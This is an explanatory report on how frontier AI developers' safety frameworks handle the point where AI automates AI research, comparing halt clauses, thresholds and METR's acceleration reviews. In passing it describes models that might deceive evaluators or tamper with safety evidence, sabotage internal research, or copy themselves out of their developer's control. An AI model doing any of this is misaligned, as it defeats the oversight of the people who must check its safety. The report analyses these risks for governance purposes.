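# Stopping or Proceeding with Stronger Safeguards When AI Begins to Automate AI Research

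## What the pledges are about and three things they could mean

Companies that train the most capable AI models now use those models to help build their successors. The models write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and they do more of this work each year. Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies on what they will do when models can take over AI research or greatly speed it up. The research automation threshold is the point at which a developer judges, under its own policy, that its models can do either.

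A developer's pledge about what it will do when AI begins to automate AI research could mean three things. The developer might promise to stop, to stop only while certain precautions are missing, or to continue while it works on the precautions. These promises can sound alike in a press release, but they lead to quite different behaviour once the threshold is reached. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that it had met its own threshold, judging by the models it expects to build rather than those it has.

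### Why AI research has a threshold of its own

Most of the dangers that developers plan for are direct, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Help with AI research harms nobody in itself, and the argument for treating it as dangerous is that it could make other dangers arrive sooner. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), automated AI research could speed up progress so much that every other threat on the company's list develops very quickly. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 because it was concerned that rapid and unpredictable advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks.

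Suppose a developer needs eighteen months to build a security upgrade, and at the present pace its models will need that upgrade in two years. The developer has six months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, the models will need the upgrade in one year, and it will arrive six months late even though the security team is working as fast as before. This assumes that AI speeds up model-building more than security work, which may not always be true. If each better model also shortens the wait for the next one, the models will need the upgrade in less than a year.

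Theft also becomes more serious when a model can do AI research. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), such a model could improve itself or other systems after being stolen or after copying itself out of its developer's control. The paper therefore treats strong research ability in AI agents as a natural deadline for having the main safety, security and governance measures ready.

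A less obvious reason is that once models do much of the research inside a company, they may also do much of the research on whether models are safe. Anthropic accepts that such models might be good at deception, and recommends that anyone assessing them at that stage consider whether the models have tampered with the key evidence. A developer that leaves its checks until after the threshold may be relying partly on analysis by the models it is checking.

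METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) list automated AI research among the dangers they watch for. Meta instead requires its testers to allow for automated AI research when they judge how far a model's other abilities could grow.

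There is now evidence that the speed-up has begun. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the figure. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next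 year.

### Safety frameworks and the if-then commitment

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the precautions they require. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September, calling it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but a California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

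The pledges are usually made up of if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, defines an if-then commitment as a promise that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to achieve this. Karnofsky is not a neutral observer, since he helped develop the idea and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

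Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could coach a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer could release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and could keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain a copy. A developer that could not meet these conditions should neither deploy nor store the model. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing earlier, at the first warning signs that the capability is close. A developer that waited for the capability itself would already be storing a model it had promised not to keep.

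The pledges were appealing partly because people who disagreed about AI could support the same wording. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can read an if-then commitment as a demand for strong precautions soon, while someone who thinks such models are very far off can read it as a promise to run some tests. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeals on much the same grounds to both camps, including people who wanted a moratorium on AI development. This is good diplomacy, but it also meant that supporters could expect very different things to happen if the condition were ever met.

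For AI research, the "then" has two main parts. One is weight security, which means protecting a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, against theft or tampering. Other precautions depend on it, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

The other is an affirmative case, a written argument by the developer that it has identified and reduced the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (goals their makers did not intend). Anthropic described the requirement in roughly these terms in February 2026, under the version of its policy then in force. The developer has to argue that the risk is under control, and reporting that its tests found nothing alarming is not enough.

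### The possible promises in symbols

Logical notation helps distinguish the promises. T stands for "the company has reached the threshold", S for "the required safeguards are in place" and D for "development continues". The symbol → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

An unconditional halt is T → ¬D. At the threshold the company stops, and no safeguard it has built makes any difference.

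Under a conditional halt, (T ∧ ¬S) → ¬D, the company stops if it reaches the threshold without the safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023) commits the company to pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever its ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

The same formula can be rewritten as (T ∧ D) → S, which means that if the company is developing past the threshold, then the safeguards are in place. The two versions are logically equivalent and require the same thing of the company, which is why people can describe one commitment in such different tones. Karnofsky's definition starts with the safeguards that must exist. A LessWrong post, *retroactive if then commitments*, starts with the stop, saying that development or deployment is halted "until mitigations Y are put in place". People dispute which description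 is fairer.

Strictly speaking, the formula for a conditional halt only states a prohibition, so it does not give the company permission to go on once S is true. Developers grant that permission separately. For instance, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model that had passed a capability threshold once it had implemented the required safeguards and done a follow-up assessment of the model's capabilities.

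A safeguard plan is T → W, where W stands for "the company works on S". It does not include D. A company could keep this promise even if its safeguards were years behind schedule, as long as it was really working on them. The goals in Anthropic's current safety roadmap are close to this type, since Anthropic calls them public goals and "not hard commitments".

A competitor-contingent commitment adds one more requirement to the conditional halt before the stop applies: (T ∧ ¬S ∧ R) → ¬D, where R is some favourable fact about rivals, such as that they are well behind or are themselves taking strong precautions. Each added requirement weakens the promise. A company that keeps a conditional halt also keeps the competitor-contingent version, but a company can break the conditional halt and still keep the competitor-contingent version.

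The table shows whether each pledge allows a company to continue once it has reached the threshold. In the middle column, the company has a comfortable lead.

| Pledge | Safeguards ready | Safeguards late, no rival close | Safeguards late, reckless rival close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional halt | No | No | No |
| Conditional halt | Yes | No | No |
| Competitor-contingent commitment | Yes | No | Yes |
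| Safeguard plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the safeguards are ready in time, only the unconditional halt requires a company to stop. An outsider who sees a well-prepared company pass the threshold therefore cannot tell which of the other two pledges it is keeping. The competitor-contingent commitment and the safeguard plan differ only when safeguards are late and the company either has a comfortable lead or has rivals who are also being careful. In a close race with a careless rival, both let the company continue even if its safeguards are late.

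The wording of the requirement about rivals also determines what a company must do when nobody knows how far behind they are. If the company promises to stop *unless* it finds that a reckless rival is close, it must stop. If it promises to stop *only if* it has good evidence that none is, it can continue. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a shift of this sort in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Anthropic used to start from strong mitigations that it might lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

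The table does not show how demanding the safeguards, S, are. If they would take a decade of new science, a conditional halt would last a decade. METR thought in 2023 that this might be the case for AI able to automate AI research, because sufficient protection might need major advances in the basic science of AI safety and information security, on a timescale nobody could predict. It suggested that a developer might therefore commit to an "indefinite pause" until enough progress had been made. If the company can finish the safeguards in two weeks, or can decide for itself that its existing ones are sufficient, the same pledge barely constrains it.

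### Stopping training, internal use or release

The letter D also covers several activities. A company can stop training new models, stop using a model internally, or stop releasing it to customers, and it can do any one of these while continuing the others. Outsiders learn little from the announcement of a "pause" until they know which activity the company has paused.

For most dangerous capabilities, release is the natural thing to stop, because the feared misuse comes from customers. Stopping release matters much less for research automation, because a company can still use an unreleased model to do AI research, which is the activity the threshold concerns. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage by AI to lie mostly with systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, because such systems could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge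 their safety.

Stopping training also leaves a gap. Existing models can still design experiments and write training code, so the company may resume from a stronger position than when it stopped. Stopping internal use does not prevent theft, since a thief can copy a model whether or not it is in use. For this reason, Karnofsky sets the condition that a developer without adequate security should not even store a dangerous model.

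METR said that what a developer must stop doing depends on which safeguard it lacks. Its 2023 example is a model that could help with biological weapons. A developer that cannot stop users from getting that help must not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that cannot protect the model's weights must secure them as well as it can and avoid developing further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough.

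The published frameworks do not all cover the same activities. METR's survey found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight, and the two groups only partly overlap. Amazon has a threshold for automated AI research and promises not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot adequately mitigate, but METR does not list it among the companies with conditions for halting development. Under that promise alone, Amazon could keep training such a model, and perhaps use it in-house, depending on what "deploy" covers.

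Lawmakers and regulators have started to treat developing a model, releasing it and using it internally as separate activities. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they review their safeguards before they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to proceed with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it only if they have found the systemic risks acceptable.

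## What the policies say happens if safeguards are not ready

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised in writing to stop part of their work if their models become dangerous before the safeguards are ready. The details have changed a lot since 2023, including which work stops and who may decide to restart it.

### Anthropic's 2023 pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic called its promise to pause scaling or delay releases perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. In a footnote, it defined "scaling" as increasing the capabilities of AI systems, whether with more computing power or better algorithms. The company therefore could not have kept the promise by freezing its computing budget and working on algorithms instead.

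Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each level. Models at the time were at ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the next level of danger. The company planned to test models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It aimed to design the tests so that they gave a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the next level. A model that fell just short of the warning at one test would have about four times the effective compute by the following test, but it would need six times as much to reach the next level. The company would therefore get the warning in time, with a little room to keep training while the tests ran.

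After a warning, Anthropic would apply the measures for the next level and continue training if those measures already existed. If they did not, it would pause training and check whether the warning was genuine. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and resume. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would keep training paused until it had defined that level and put in place its containment measures, which were mainly about security. If the model had already passed the level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them.

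This is quite a strict conditional halt, (T ∧ ¬S) → ¬D. Anthropic described the pause as temporary when it announced the policy, but could not end it quickly. Even after a false alarm, it had to update the policy before it resumed training. The board of directors had to approve any update, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also receives the company's safety reports. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

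Version 1.0, however, had no working trigger for AI research. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. AI research appeared only in some early guesses about ASL-4, which included a model whose weights would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI development programme. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so a research trigger might have followed under the same strict procedure. But Anthropic had changed the procedure by the time it added a research trigger.

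### Anthropic's restrictions from October 2024

In version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic (2024) added the research automation threshold and a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The section covers a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards which the company cannot put in place immediately. In that situation, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", whereas it had previously promised to begin with a pause. Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, has a section with the same title, and version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, has the same wording as 2.0.

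To do this, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, may approve interim measures. These must give the same assurance as the ASL-3 standard but be quicker or simpler to set up. For a model already in use, the company might block some answers or use a weaker model for certain subjects. If the problem is security, it might move the weights to an isolated network with no other purpose. The two officials share their plan with the board and the Trust but do not need approval from either. If several measures would be safe enough, Anthropic said it would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least.

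If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic "will" withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold or, if the problem is security, delete the weights. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to do either. Deletion is in one respect more drastic than a pause, because the company loses a model it has already paid to train.

Under the section's final rule, Anthropic will not train models at least as capable as the one that needs the ASL-3 Security Standard. Staff compare each new model with the existing one during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and pause the run if the new model catches up. The run can resume once Anthropic has implemented the standard and established that it is sufficient for the new model.

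### How much must fail before training stops

Read literally, the limit on training applies whether or not the other steps fail, although the order of the steps suggests that training would stop last. An interim measure covers the model that Anthropic already has, while the limit on training its successors applies until Anthropic meets the security standard. An isolated network might satisfy both requirements, since Anthropic's own example of an interim measure is one that meets the ASL-3 standard.

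Suppose Anthropic finds that a model, A, can do all the work of a junior researcher, and that its security falls short of ASL-3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve an isolated network for A's weights. Researchers may be able to keep using A, because the policy does not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which covers use by customers and staff, for this threshold. They can also keep training a newer model, B, but must stop if B becomes as capable as A before Anthropic meets the security standard.

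The stop applies only if Anthropic concludes that A has crossed the threshold or fails to show that it has not, the security standard is not in place, and another model catches up with A. Under the 2023 procedure, a warning sign in A alone would have been enough to pause A's training. The later version does have one restriction that applies earlier. If a model is just barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer can, but does not have to, set a limit below the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 measures are ready.

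The limit on training is still a conditional halt, but here S includes only security, and D covers only models at least as capable as A. The rule for A itself is looser. If I stands for "adequate interim measures are in place", Anthropic has to delete A's weights only when T ∧ ¬S ∧ ¬I holds. This is reasonable if the interim measures are as good as the standard. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve those measures, also make the final decision on whether the company has met the standard.

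Anthropic's policy could be read as allowing training to continue when security is ready but the affirmative case is not. In version 2.0 Anthropic only expected to need such a case, but from version 2.1 it committed to developing one for models able to replace a junior researcher. The limit on training, however, refers only to the ASL-3 Security Standard, and Anthropic said in a footnote that meeting this standard is enough to continue training, whether or not the deployment standard is met.

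There is a reasonable argument on the other side. Anthropic listed the affirmative case among the safeguards required at this threshold, and elsewhere in the policy it said it would restrict deployment and scaling if it could not show that it had met the required safeguards. The footnote was also written with the deployment standard in mind and does not mention the affirmative case. Under the policy, the company settles unintended ambiguities like this one by following the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and tries to clarify the wording in the next update.

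The clauses fit the more serious research threshold even less well. From version 2.1, Anthropic had a separate threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Those models needed at least an ASL-4 Security Standard, designed to stop theft by states, and Anthropic said it also expected to require an affirmative case. The section on restrictions, however, refers throughout to ASL-3. Anthropic's general promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards would still have applied, and one could extend the ASL-3 steps by analogy. But the company had not written down what it would stop, or in what order, if it reached this threshold without ASL-4 security.

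Anthropic also promised to prepare for pauses by warning people inside the company that they might happen, and by running exercises for incidents that included "pausing training in response to reaching Capability Thresholds". It planned to have an outside party review about once a year whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

These clauses were in force until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table of contents in version 3.1, dated 2 April 2026, no longer lists the section on restricting deployment and scaling.

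### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) covers three areas, including AI self-improvement, and has two levels of danger, High and Critical. For self-improvement, a model reaches High when it is roughly as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical when it can fully automate AI research.

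At High, the only safeguard OpenAI lists for self-improvement is a set of security controls. For hacking, a model at High also needs safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The difference is a little odd, given how much internal use matters for research automation. OpenAI reasoned that High is an early milestone, and that by then it should have made significant progress on the much larger investments in safety research and security that it would need at Critical.

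Other parts of the framework may fill some of the gap. OpenAI promises not to deploy any model at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. As a potential response to models that can carry out long tasks without direction, it also lists a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or above. But a company with good security could reach High for self-improvement, keep training the model and give it to its researchers, and still meet the requirement specific to self-improvement.

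OpenAI says that models at the High level must have appropriate security controls during development, but it never mentions stopping development at that level. The requirement still implies that development must stop if the controls are not in place. In practice, though, a promise that doesn't mention stopping is probably easier to treat as a task for the security team.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains nearly identical instructions for biological and chemical weapons and for hacking.

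On its own, the clause requires only that safeguards be "specified", so OpenAI could end the halt by writing down which safeguards are good enough, before building any of them. That is weaker than a halt that lasts until the safeguards work. OpenAI closes most of this gap elsewhere in the framework by requiring safeguards at Critical that sufficiently minimise the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Together, the two passages create a conditional halt that lasts until OpenAI has both specified the safeguards and put them in place.

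OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. If the update specifies the safeguards, the instruction to halt will not apply when a model reaches the threshold. The instruction works best as a default for a company surprised by its models' capabilities. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, which is an important part of any such policy.

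Under the first version of the framework, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI allowed further development only of models with a "post-mitigation" score of high or below. Work on a model with Critical abilities could therefore continue if mitigations lowered its score enough, and OpenAI had to measure the result. By 2025 OpenAI considered it a flawed approach to rerun capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on. It now assesses each safeguard separately, which may well be better science but leaves more to judgment, because no single score has to fall below a threshold.

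OpenAI does not explain in its framework whether "further development" means work on only the model that reached Critical or on every model of similar or greater ability. For self-improvement, this could decide whether the halt achieves anything, since a model that is no longer in training can still help design the next one.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", since leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

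This is fairly similar to Anthropic's arrangement under versions 2.0 to 2.2. At both companies the chief executive has a central part in deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and the board learns of the decision or can overturn it, but neither policy requires the board's consent before the company proceeds. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the threshold is too permissive and hard to measure, and that the clause has a "built-in escape hatch". It proposes halting at a fixed score on a METR measure of how long a task AI can complete, as evaluated by an independent body. An independent evaluator would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but would still need access to unreleased models and the power to stop a training run.

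### Whether OpenAI's wording is still in force

The April 2025 wording appears to still be in force, but OpenAI has said it will change the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. Two months later, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted the instruction to halt as current policy.

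A near-identical clause for hacking became relevant when OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that a coming model, Astra, might be at Critical for hacking. The company had paused some training but continued other work on Astra that met its strictest security requirements. It did not call this the halt that its framework prescribes, and it had not yet made a final judgment about the model. Even so, the episode suggests that OpenAI is more likely to stop and restart individual pieces of work than to shut down development as a whole. It also said in the post that it would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach.

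On 1 September OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds. *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was at Critical for hacking and said it was the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI had therefore not yet used the halt clause for self-improvement.

A replacement could be stricter in one respect. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be a requirement before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). That would be D → S, with no T, so the company would need its safeguards in order for every such run, even if it decided that a model was below the threshold. But OpenAI wrote "should", described full safety cases as an aspiration, and said that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices,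 so for now this is closer to a safeguard plan. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and release, including isolated environments for models in training and alignment tests around internal use.

### Google DeepMind's option to hold development

Google DeepMind has left itself more options. Under the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning threshold before the mitigations were ready. It therefore did not have to pause development, whether the danger involved machine-learning research or something else. If A stands for "the company adopts additional protocols", the promise is (T ∧ ¬S) → (¬D ∨ A). A company can keep this promise without stopping anything,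 though the protocols were supposed to ensure that no model reached a dangerous level unprotected.

Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so the 2024 wording is poor evidence of what the company promises today. In September 2025 it said that the safety reviews it carries out before external launches would also cover large-scale internal use of models at its machine-learning research levels. Such internal use is the activity that matters most for research automation. But the reviews are a condition on using a model, and a company could satisfy that condition while training the next one.

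### The clauses side by side

The table compares the Anthropic and OpenAI clauses that relate to AI research. It omits the exceptions that apply when competitors are reckless, which weaken these promises further.

| Clause and date | Verb | What stops | What ends the stop | Who decides | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023); no research trigger yet | "commit to pause" | Training, release or both | Next safety level defined and its containment measures in place, or proof of a false alarm | Test result starts the pause; board approves the policy update needed to resume | Conditional halt |
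| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025), existing model | "may" approve interim measures, otherwise "will" delete weights | Storage and all use of the model | Nothing, once the weights are gone | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures | Conditional halt that interim measures can prevent |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2, new models | "will not train" | Training of equally or more capable models | ASL-3 Security Standard in place and sufficient | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Conditional halt, on security only |
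| OpenAI, High self-improvement (April 2025) | "require" | Nothing named; development without security controls would break the promise | High-level security controls in place | Chief executive or designate, with advice; board can reverse | Conditional halt by implication |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement (April 2025) | "halt" | Further development | Safeguards specified, then in place during development | Chief executive or designate, with advice; board can reverse | Conditional halt |

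## How a company decides that the threshold has been reached

Until a company accepts that one of its models has reached the threshold, a clause requiring it to halt has no effect, however weak its safeguards are. The definition of the threshold and the choice of who applies it therefore each matter about as much as the clause itself.

Research automation is harder to test for than most of the other dangers developers list. A developer can find out whether a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen by asking it questions. To judge whether AI is speeding up research, the developer has to look at the whole company's output over many months and guess how fast the company would have moved without AI.

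### Definitions from 2024 to 2026

Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, a model reached the research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Version 2.1, from March 2025, split these into two thresholds and clarified which abilities required safeguards beyond ASL-3. Staff could test for the entry-level ability fairly directly, by giving a model the kind of work junior researchers do. The policy no longer contains that threshold, and the remaining definition is based on replacing the whole research staff or on the pace of progress.

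Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean up to five times the cost of those employees. It is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. For this second test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

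The baseline is either the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision settled a case that had come up in discussion. In this case, a company's progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI brings it back up to the old rate. AI has doubled the rate of progress the company would otherwise have had, but the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the two effects might keep cancelling out and progress might continue at that rate. It wants the threshold to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI at a growing pace, and it admits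 that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July decision makes sense if the worry is that faster progress will make safeguards late. It makes less sense if the worry is that models doing most of the research could interfere with it, because models would be doing most of the research in this case too. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage.

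OpenAI and Google DeepMind use broadly similar definitions. OpenAI considers its Critical level for self-improvement reached if either an early or a late sign appears. The early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had one level for models that substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at comparable cost. A company that had doubled its rate of progress could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold but be far short of OpenAI's late sign.

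### Why doubled productivity is not enough

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as the baseline would give in two. In its example, a company's computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, which multiplies its effective compute by 9. Two such years would multiply it by 81, so the company reaches the threshold if it makes an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling the yearly gain from 9-fold to 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the baseline pace. In general, if ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by *g* each year, the threshold is a gain of *g*² in one year.

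Automating research mainly speeds up progress in algorithms, because AI researchers cannot build new data centres. The table continues Anthropic's example, with computing power growing threefold throughout.

| Kind of year | Computing power | Algorithms | Effective compute | Ordinary years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
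| Algorithms improve three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

In this example, work on algorithms has to go three times as fast for overall progress to double. The researchers have to speed up by more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that an experiment that takes only an afternoon to set up can still wait for a training run. Anthropic's policy also says that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's researchers would need to work perhaps ten times as fast to double the company's progress today.

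A company can therefore report large productivity gains and still be below the threshold. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold gain very unlikely. A gain of that size would be as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, meetings included. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but according to Brinsa, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

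### Anthropic's estimates and METR's reviews

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level threshold, which was still in force. The company published its first Risk Report that month. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report's section on automated research relied largely on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

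METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR learned little about the overall level of risk from the survey, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A more basic problem was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully.

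By August, the size of the speed-up had become the central question. Anthropic said in its Risk Report that month that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that the models did so well on them that the tests no longer registered further improvement. Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

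Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

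The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research nearly that precisely. A company that has to answer yes or no can still answer "no" based on a figure like 1.97, and the public will see only the answer.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

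Anthropic's view in August was close to "probably not yet", and METR's was "plausibly crossed". These views are compatible, since someone who put the chance at 40% could accept either description. A company's response at 40% depends on the burden of proof. In version 2.0, Anthropic required a written argument that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, and it would have struggled to make that argument about a model that had plausibly crossed. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is, so a company that only suspects it has crossed can carry on as before.

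### METR's assessment of the pace

METR based its review on the larger investigation that found a roughly doubled pace, and published both on the same day. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

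METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free tokens (usage of Anthropic's models), which it used mostly to analyse data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees for such work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Midway through the work, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

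The published part of the analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it is narrower than the range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis. METR also based its overall conclusion on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team settled on a pace about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

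The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the latest internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Based on the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. Outsiders following product launches might therefore have missed the acceleration.

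METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI became the main cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The staff were still leading the research, although they described "signs of life" in more autonomous work by the models. Even read cautiously, this evidence seems enough to meet Anthropic's attribution test, which requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible.

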